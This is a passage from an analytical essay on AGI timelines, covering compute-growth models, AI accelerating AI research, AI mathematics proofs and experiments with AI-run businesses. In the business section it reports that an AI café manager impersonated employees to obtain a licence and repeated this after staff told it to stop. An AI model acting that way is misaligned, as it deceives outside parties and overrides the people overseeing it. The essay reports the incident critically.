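
The result depends heavily on the assumed range:

| Where the required increase might lie | AGI in the first four years | In the next four | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the next 6 powers of ten | 72% | 23% | 5% |
| Within the next 12 | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| Within the next 24 | 18% | 6% | 76% |
| Between 5 and 17 powers of ten away | 0% | 6% | 94% |

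In the last row, the yearly chance is zero during the fast years and rises afterwards. So we can conclude that it peaks around 2030 only if we believe that AGI may be within reach of the next few powers of ten, and we can't learn that from data on chips and power stations. The chance also depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is uncertain: with the 12-power range and fourfold growth in training compute, the chance in the first four years ranges from 30% to 72% across Whitfill and colleagues' interval for algorithmic progress.

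AGI may also need a new idea more than a larger computer. The argument would still partly hold, because companies use the same researchers and chips to look for new ideas. Todd notes that new methods, such as training models to reason, have arrived every year or two, while deeper advances have come roughly once a decade.

### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues modelled the effect of slower compute growth on METR's trend. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve through experiments that themselves use compute. If compute for training and compute for experiments both grow at rate g, then

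growth rate of the time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute, and λ/β measures how strongly algorithms respond to experimental compute. Both are constants, so if compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves too. The estimate for γ is 0.454, so ten times as much training compute, with the same algorithms, makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

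If a company's compute grew by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of four, the model implies that the time horizon would take almost 14 months to double instead of four. Getting from month-long tasks to year-long ones would take about four years instead of 14 months.

Their own forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. In that forecast, AI can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend continued. But they started from the older trend, in which task length doubles every seven months. If the recent faster pace holds, AI will reach month-long tasks before much of the slowdown happens, and the slowdown will mostly delay longer tasks and higher reliability.

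To test the model, they compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family use the same algorithms. The time horizon rose fairly steadily with compute but seemed to level off for the largest models. If the forecast includes this levelling off, AI reaches week-long tasks seven years later than the trend predicts. GPT-6 Astra can reportedly already do tasks of about a working week, which, if correct, is strong evidence against that version of the forecast.

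A more important objection is to the model's assumption that compute, not researchers, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out AI speeding up its own development simply by doing more research. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45%. Millions of AI researchers might make a bigger difference, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives reasons to think a compute shortage wouldn't necessarily stop them.

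### The cost of reasoning for longer

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that extra compute may improve AI less than it used to, because the returns to reinforcement learning and longer thinking fall as companies scale them up, while the costs rise. OpenAI's tests of o1 show this pattern for thinking time. The model solved more coding problems when it thought for longer, but each equal gain in accuracy took several times as much thinking as the last.

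Wiblin shared this worry in January 2026, when he suggested that longer thinking might explain more than half of the previous year's gains and that AI was on course to cost more than human workers. He changed his mind because Redwood Research found that successful AI runs on METR's tasks still cost about 3% as much as human work, even as the tasks got longer. Models think for longer partly because people give them bigger jobs, which also cost more when humans do them. At 3%, a company could let a model think roughly 30 times longer before it cost as much as a person, though Wiblin expects this to bring only a one-off improvement.

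Redwood's result comes from one benchmark, and it addresses only part of the objection, because running a model can stay cheap while training a better one gets more expensive. The cost of running agents does seem to be under control for now. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying compute grew only 2.6-fold.

### Could AI pay for its own expansion?

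Todd thinks enough revenue might overcome some of these limits. He estimates that the leading AI companies' revenue is about $100 billion a year and growing more than fivefold annually. Another hundredfold increase in compute after 2028 would cost trillions of dollars, but revenue could reach that level within one to three years at its current growth rate. TSMC has spent only $150 billion on new capacity in the past five years, so its customers could fund a much larger expansion.

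Sustaining the growth in computing power would soon require enormous spending. Epoch AI estimates that world spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, spending must rise about 2.7 times a year for the amount of new computing power to quadruple annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of current world output. Funding is already under strain. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed that capital spending by five of the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

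AI could earn $19 trillion a year only by doing a large share of the world's work, and by then it would probably already be transformative. Revenue can therefore help fund the final steps to transformative AI, but it can't restart progress that has stalled well before then. Revenue also takes years to increase the supply of chips. If a company commits money to a new fab in 2028, the fab will start producing chips in 2032 or 2033.

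None of these limits would stop progress entirely. Epoch points out that even if spending stopped rising, companies would keep adding chips to their stock, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could keep training new models.

### Pauses, regulation and war

People could also deliberately slow AI down well before it reaches any physical limit. AI companies paused some of their own work in 2026, and Amodei called on the industry to pace development. According to Wiblin, more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement asking for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of progress. Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also want the world to be able to coordinate a pause if one proves necessary.

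The delay to AGI would depend on what stopped. If every company stopped training for a year while chip factories kept running, the companies would restart with far more compute and could make up some of the lost time. A ban on new data centres would be harder to recover from. If only one company paused, its rivals could carry on, and AGI might arrive at almost the same time.

Wars and recessions could cause unintended delays. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* said that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of compute, though it could slow data centre construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

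A war over Taiwan would do much more damage. Todd cites a Metaculus forecast from February 2025 that gave a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030. He expects an invasion to destroy most of TSMC's fabs and cut off the supply of new AI chips. Companies could continue with the chips they already had, and new American fabs might restore some production within a couple of years. A war could also lead governments to invest heavily in AI for military advantage, which would offset part of the delay.

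## Models of AI speeding up AI research

Todd's argument for a slowdown after 2030 assumes that people still do most of the research. If AI could take over that work, a shortage of human researchers would no longer matter much. The mathematician I. J. Good described an extreme version of this idea in 1965, when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

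In the current form of the argument, AI does part of the work of improving algorithms, the better algorithms let the same chips train a more capable AI, and the new AI then does a larger part of the work. People call this recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026) notes that some use the term for any feedback from AI's abilities to its development, while others mean only AI that improves itself with no human help. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore ask more narrowly whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Full automation of research doesn't guarantee it, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the AI researchers' abilities.

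### The returns to research

A simple growth model makes the condition exact. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms and R the research effort that goes into improving them. Then

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

where λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time (it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work) and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If research effort grows steadily, A ends up growing λ/β times as fast. That ratio is r, the returns to research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who made r central to the debate in a 2025 report for Forethought, describe it as the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

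If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. If λ is 1 and r is 1.25, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If r is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before, and the growth rate falls toward zero.

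Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency, research staff and compute for experiments have all roughly tripled each year, which gives r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1, exactly on the border. Other published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. With the same growth in inputs, r would be 0.4 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end. Davidson and Houlden's follow-up to the Forethought report uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. Because these estimates fall on both sides of 1, we can't tell from the historical record whether an explosion would follow full automation. r could also fall as algorithms approach their limits.

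### What unautomated tasks do to the total

The condition on r applies once AI does all of the research. Until then, the tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, total output rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

A tenfold speed-up on half of the work gives 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Total gain if that share goes 10 times as fast | Total gain if it takes no time at all |
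|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Most of the acceleration would come late, because automating the last few human tasks raises the maximum speed of research far more than automating the first half of the work does. Research might speed up only modestly until shortly before AI could do nearly all of the work.

Anthropic has already run into this limit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code. The limit also makes it hard to interpret the company's report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, of METR, points out that if other work originally took half of engineers' time and was a strict bottleneck, the amount of code could at most double.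 For it to increase eightfold, engineers must have changed how they work, or the other work was never a strict bottleneck. Much of the extra code may also be worth less than the old code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

AI may also run out of research that it can speed up. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham and Shetty compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches and leaves the high ones to people. Some parts of AI development also have a natural limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI will probably progress in spurts, as agents exhaust one kind of improvement before they can help with the next.

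### Whether scarce compute stops the acceleration

Even an unlimited supply of automated researchers would need chips to test their ideas. OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. The dispute is over how well extra thinking can substitute for experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace another. In a standard formula that gives researchers and compute equal weight, with compute held fixed, an infinite number of AI researchers would only double research output if the elasticity were 0.5. At 0.83, output could rise at most 32-fold, and at 1 or above it could rise without limit.

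In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, using data on how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed. Their first specification gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which means researchers could easily replace compute. Their second allowed for the possibility that experiments may have to grow along with the leading models to be informative. The elasticity then fell to about zero, which would stop an intelligence explosion that relied on better software alone. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive.

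Forethought's case against a hard limit is that AI researchers could choose their experiments better and learn more from small ones, while better algorithms would reduce the compute each experiment needs. But Hans Gundlach and others recently found that algorithms have improved much more for large models than for small ones, which casts doubt on how useful small experiments are. In an extreme version of this pattern, the available training compute would cap the gains from better algorithms, and further discoveries would not help until companies bought more chips. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for other kinds.

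An experiment could help settle this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. That would be expensive, so they also propose using AI labour in place of human labour. Another option they propose is just to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

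### From time horizons to an automated coder

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model estimates when the automated coder will arrive. It projects the growth of effective compute and uses METR's results to convert that into a time horizon. In the model, the automated coder arrives when the horizon reaches a length that the forecaster has to choose, because nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to do before it can replace a company's programmers.

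Before then, AI that does part of the coding speeds up progress towards that point. The model calculates how many experiments a company can run from its coding labour and compute. It multiplies the result by "research taste", which is how good the researchers (human or AI) are at choosing experiments, to get the total research effort. More effort improves the algorithms, with diminishing returns. Better algorithms raise effective compute, so the next increase in the horizon comes sooner.

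Once coding is fully automated, extra coding labour adds little because compute limits the number of experiments. The pace of research then depends mainly on how quickly AI's research taste improves and how quickly ideas become harder to find. There is little evidence on taste. Anthropic compared research decisions made by its staff and by Claude, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the Claude model Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

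The arrival date of the automated coder depends most on the current doubling time, the horizon that full coding automation requires, and whether later doublings get faster. The table shows how the last two interact, assuming a starting horizon of three hours and a first doubling that takes four months. The 10% figure is only illustrative.

| Pace of doubling | Months to a work-year horizon | Months to a 100-work-year horizon |
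|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4 months | 38 | 64 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 25 | 33 |

The choice of required horizon changes the date by more than two years in the first row but by less than eight months in the second, because there the doubling time shrinks so fast that the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

The main published criticism of the group's earlier model, the one behind *AI 2027*, concerned its use of a curve of this second kind. In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal argued that the data gave the curve little support. Titotal added that because the curve reaches infinity within a few years, the model produced early dates almost regardless of the starting horizon. Eli Lifland, replying for the AI Futures Project, accepted some of the errors titotal had found and revised the model, but he defended the shape of the curve. He argued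 that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than any exponential.

That reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the faster growth starts at horizons of hours or weeks, which is what matters for a date around 2030. The December 2025 version also assumes that AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated, which is the main reason its date for the automated coder is a few years later than the earlier model's.

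### What the companies measured in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside AI companies. Several such measurements appeared in 2026.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads" the work, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large portions of a task under close direction,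 and none was at AL5.

The share of work that Claude leads does not directly measure how much it speeds up research. If the 26% that Claude led took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the rest. It could also be smaller, because people tend to hand over the easier tasks first and do many more of them once they take less effort. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method that would let outsiders compare companies.

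OpenAI said in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing the work and setting priorities. Willison (2026) describes a chart from OpenAI's report in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, with most of the increase after late July. He guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows that researchers use agents heavily, but not how much faster the research goes. The jump in spending came during the period of slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's task data.

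In another September paper, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others write that some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects lasting months.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues used the available figures to estimate whether the feedback already sustains itself. Their condition is that the product of three quantities is greater than 1: r, the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the number of points added when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). They take r as 1 and estimate the number of points at 6.5, so each point has to raise research effort by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

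To estimate the actual gain, the paper starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude, which over 16 points compounds at about 9% a point. The paper therefore concludes that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening. It considers the fourfold figure very likely too high, and a lower figure would mean weaker feedback. But the gain per point could be much larger over the latest few points than the average over all 16. Two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

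Feedback could double a company's pace of progress well before it reached the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. With the paper's figures, the product is about 0.56. If staff and compute kept growing at their usual rates, feedback of that strength would eventually make algorithmic efficiency grow at least 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or 2.3, times as fast as it would without feedback. The extra speed would fade if staff and compute stopped growing.

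Anthropic had reported no sustained twofold acceleration before METR's November assessment. METR estimated that the company's capability index had recently grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate. The assessment is the closest thing to an outside check on a company's claims. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

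METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. Zvi points out that the redacted evidence includes METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

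Employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By the formula for partial automation, a twelvefold speed-up on about 55% of the work would double the overall pace, so the two findings are compatible. Taken at face value, the increase from six to 12 would also pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher on the index. But the figures came from interviews and informal Slack polls. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Staff can also be right about how much faster they finish their own tasks and still overestimate the effect on the company's progress.

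METR and Anthropic differ over how to classify the result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a reply reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions match his own, though it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. He defended the redactions, saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within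 weeks.

This acceleration could also stay narrow. The feedback loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues think such progress may come with gains in mathematics and programming but much slower gains in messier work. AI research could then speed up for years without transforming the economy. But a narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn new jobs from very few examples, which would quickly spread the progress to other fields.

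Companies could publish much of the data needed to narrow these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside each company, the share of technical advances that AI produces, and the split of research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models. They found no public data on the share spent on running AI models to do research.

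## Tests of AI on open-ended work

If AI mainly gets better at programming and mathematics, AI research could keep speeding up while most other work changes little. The most serious technical case against 2030 starts from this possibility, and Todd's 80,000 Hours article sets it out even though the article argues for early dates. According to this case, AI improves fastest at tasks whose answers a program can check, whereas most valuable work is badly defined, takes months and depends on detailed knowledge of a particular company or client. Progress on such work would be slower or would have to wait for a breakthrough, so AI would remain a tool and people would remain the bottleneck. Once companies had automated the checkable tasks, AI revenue would stop growing, and so would the investment that pays for better models.

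The argument works only if all three premises are true. If each were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance of all three being true would be only about 51%.

### Mathematics and automatic checking

Few people in this debate dispute that AI learns fastest where feedback is quick and plentiful. A program can mark thousands of attempts at a maths problem, but a company that changes its prices gets one result, months later, and can't see what would have happened otherwise. Wiblin calls the speed and amount of feedback "feedback density", and reports that METR and others consider it the best single predictor of where AI will improve fastest.

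In July 2026 he was nevertheless a little surprised that AI hadn't done more in mathematics. Its main achievement by then came from an unreleased OpenAI model, which had disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem, the problem of how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so few had tried to disprove it.

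His complaint was soon out of date. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results that a model had found using about $2,000 of computation in total. Each had a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program, the kernel, tests each step against basic axioms. Unlike an AI model, which uses statistics, the kernel uses strict logic. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another.

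A formal check shows that a proof is valid, but not that it is original. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not named or released. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results and that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, which is about one family for every 11 problems. The average result took as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

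Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI accepts that some of the others may contain errors. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the independent group of mathematicians that advised on the release confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them. OpenAI's account of how the model worked is harder to check than the proofs. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it didn't publish the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised people to treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model.

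The most celebrated result in the release concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It states that the zeros of a certain function, apart from a simple known set, all have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, a weaker statement known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that this work didn't follow the model's standard procedure. The three-hour average is therefore a poor guide to the resources it used. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have worked through this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

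Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checkers ran several independent programs on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

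Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, so that statement also had to be checked against the Riemann hypothesis. The Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) ("The Riemann hypothesis") describes how two comparison tools did this. They also matched Alpöge's other main theorems, which extend the result to a wider family of functions. Inc. Russia reports that Sutherland had finished a separate series of checks by 27 November, and that all the main checks succeeded.

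The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It had not decided by December whether to pay, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

Nobody outside Anthropic has verified how much of the work Claude did. According to Alpöge's account, summarised in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from the work of Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 had proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting. One of Stepanov's techniques fails for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, and Alpöge credits it with the crucial steps near the end, some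 of which he has yet to master. Because an expert chose the approach, the proof isn't a test of what Claude can do alone.

All this fits the first premise very well, and a sceptic can accept every theorem and still keep the argument. The results are stronger evidence against a different objection, that language models only repeat what they have read. How much of the mathematics is new remains uncertain. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford finds many familiar ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof but "completely different ingredients" in Alpöge's. His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to tell whether the newer proof contains a deep conceptual advance.

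Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, points out that mathematicians now know it is correct without knowing what it is. Alpöge withheld Claude's written explanation because he thought it unreadable. Explaining why something is true is a large part of a mathematician's job, and no program can grade the explanation. The gap between checkable and open-ended work seems to exist within mathematics too.

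### Work without an answer key

The second premise is about what jobs consist of. 80,000 Hours (2025) contrasted making an accurate diagnosis, which AI could already do, with guiding a patient through six months of treatment as their needs change. Similarly, software engineers spend much of their time deciding what to build, coordinating with colleagues and understanding enormous programs.

A randomised trial that METR published in 2025 shows how much such context can matter. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects that they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed that it had cut their time by 20%.

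That trial used AI tools from early 2025. In METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and kept some of the tasks on which it would have helped them most out of the study. By 2026, the original trial no longer supported the claim that AI slows experts down on familiar projects. Its finding about self-assessment still matters, because much of the evidence about AI at work comes from people's impressions.

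Two tests from autumn 2025 show how much AI results depend on how well specified the work is. OpenAI's GDPval consists of well-specified computer tasks that experienced professionals designed across 44 occupations, from estate agency to financial advice. Wiblin reports that the best models beat the human version about 40% of the time. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, used whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and counted a project as completed if a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent at its launch completed 2.5% of projects. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, so the 2.5% is a poor measure of today's AI. But the two tests came out within weeks of each other, and models that looked close to professional standard on GDPval failed almost all of the Remote Labor Index projects.

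Some of this difficulty comes from how people organise work, which they can change. An accounting firm could split a client's monthly accounts into hundreds of reconciliations that software can check, leaving a few difficult decisions to a partner. If many jobs can be divided this way, AI could take over much of the economy's work without becoming good at open-ended projects. The second premise is strongest for work where most of the effort goes into deciding what the task is, as in running a company.

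### Businesses run by AI

Several experiments have put AI in charge of exactly that. Wiblin reviewed them in July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and some other recent models appeared:

| Test | Set-up | Earlier result | Result by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Short professional tasks, AI's version against a human's | AI preferred about 40% of the time | Human version preferred to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
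| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine with $500 | About $1,000 at the end | About $10,000; a good human could make over $60,000, its designers think |
| AA-Briefcase | A month of office work with thousands of messy files | None, as the test was new | Fable completed everything in about 3% of tasks |
| Café in Stockholm | Manage a real business | $18,000 in the bank at the start | $2,000 after two months |
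| Shop in San Francisco | Manage a real business | $94,000 in the bank at the start | $64,000 after about three months |

GDPval's two results aren't strictly comparable, because people judged the first and AI models judged the second. But less than a year earlier, the AI judges had preferred the human work, so Wiblin is confident that the tested models improved a lot.

In the vending test, profit rose 19-fold in a year, and another sixfold rise would match the human estimate. Extrapolating from that would be rash, because a model could catch up at once if it happened to find the best strategy, which is to bargain suppliers' prices down to almost nothing and sell only high-margin goods, such as family-sized bags of Doritos. Some recent models have also earned less because their developers trained them to avoid ruthless tactics. The models generally fail to step back and work out how to win,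 which most people would do first.

AA-Briefcase's 3% counts only tasks in which the model got everything right, so a model can score that low while doing most of the work correctly. If each task had 30 requirements and a model met each one 89% of the time, it would complete about 3% of tasks. An employer could get a lot of use out of such a model if someone checked its work, though it couldn't replace the person doing the checking.

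The AI Village, a project in which several models try to get things done in the real world, has achieved little in one to two years. Its agents raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 worth of merchandise and organised an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. Earlier models lost track of their tasks and needed human help, while newer ones mostly spend too long planning and get too little done.

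Andon Labs runs the café and the shop. Mona, the café's AI manager, hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied for permission to put tables outside, using a floor plan it had invented. To get an alcohol licence, it impersonated an Andon Labs employee, and after the staff told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. It also ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no way to cook them. Luna, the shop's AI manager, handles day-to-day work fairly well but does almost no long-term strategic planning.

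Each of these businesses is a single case, with no matching human-run business for comparison. Most new cafés fail anyway, and high rent explains most of the shop's losses. The experiments are better evidence of what kinds of mistakes AI managers make than of how far those managers fall short of people. For example, impersonating staff to get a licence would get a human manager sacked, however much money the business made.

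These tests also can't settle the third premise, which concerns the rate of improvement. Wiblin thinks the models have gone "from catastrophic failure to mere failure", but no test shows whether the gap between clean and messy work is narrowing or widening. It isn't clear what it would mean for a model to be 20% better at mathematics and 10% better at running a café. METR found similar rates of progress on the cleaner and messier tasks in its own collection, but a program can score even the messier ones, so they are still very different from running a café.

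### Whether skills carry over

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, called AI agents slop and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin attributes the general change of mood at that time mainly to Claude Opus 4.5, which was reliable enough at each step that handing over a well-specified task had become quicker than doing it by hand.

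Karpathy's reversal counts against sceptical forecasts that agents needed some new ability, such as learning on the job, before they could be useful. As far as Wiblin can tell, agents became useful without AI having made progress on any such ability. But Karpathy was describing programming, which companies had made their top priority and where feedback is unusually good. He also didn't measure his own output, and METR's trial shows how badly skilled programmers can misjudge theirs. His reversal is good evidence that agents passed a threshold in programming. We can't infer from it when they will do so in fields where work is harder to check, or whether he had changed his expected date for AGI.

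There are some signs of change outside programming. In January 2026 the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin said AI's reports were impressive for a few sentences and garbage after that. By May he said agents did in hours or days what took people with master's degrees and PhDs in finance weeks or months. Todd also cites a New York Times test in which most people preferred AI's writing to that of famous novelists, including Ursula K. Le Guin. An earlier Claude model had been terrible at Pokémon, but Fable 5 finished the video game Pokémon FireRed in 50 hours, about as fast as a person, using only what was on the screen.

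These examples show that AI is improving at work other than mathematics and code, but they don't show why. Skills learned on checkable problems may be carrying over, in which case more training on such problems could eventually produce a competent manager. Or companies may be training models directly on financial analysis and fiction. If so, each new field would need its own effort, and work that is rare or hard to simulate would come last. Wiblin considers which explanation is right to be one of the four main uncertainties about AGI's date, and notes that if the companies know the answer from their own experiments, they haven't published it.

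### Abilities that may be missing

Some sceptics expect more than slow progress. They think current models lack something that extra training of the same kind won't supply.

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI lacks an important ability, continual learning, which means getting better at a job by doing it. Companies normally fix a model's parameters before releasing it, so it doesn't learn from its work as an employee does. After six months, an employee knows which clients complain most and which spreadsheets contain errors. In a 2025 essay, Patel compared working with AI to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, then giving notes on what went wrong to the next student, who has never played. Even good notes wouldn't teach that student to play. Patel argues that AI won't learn most jobs without continual learning and much greater efficiency at learning from examples, and that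 these will take a large breakthrough.

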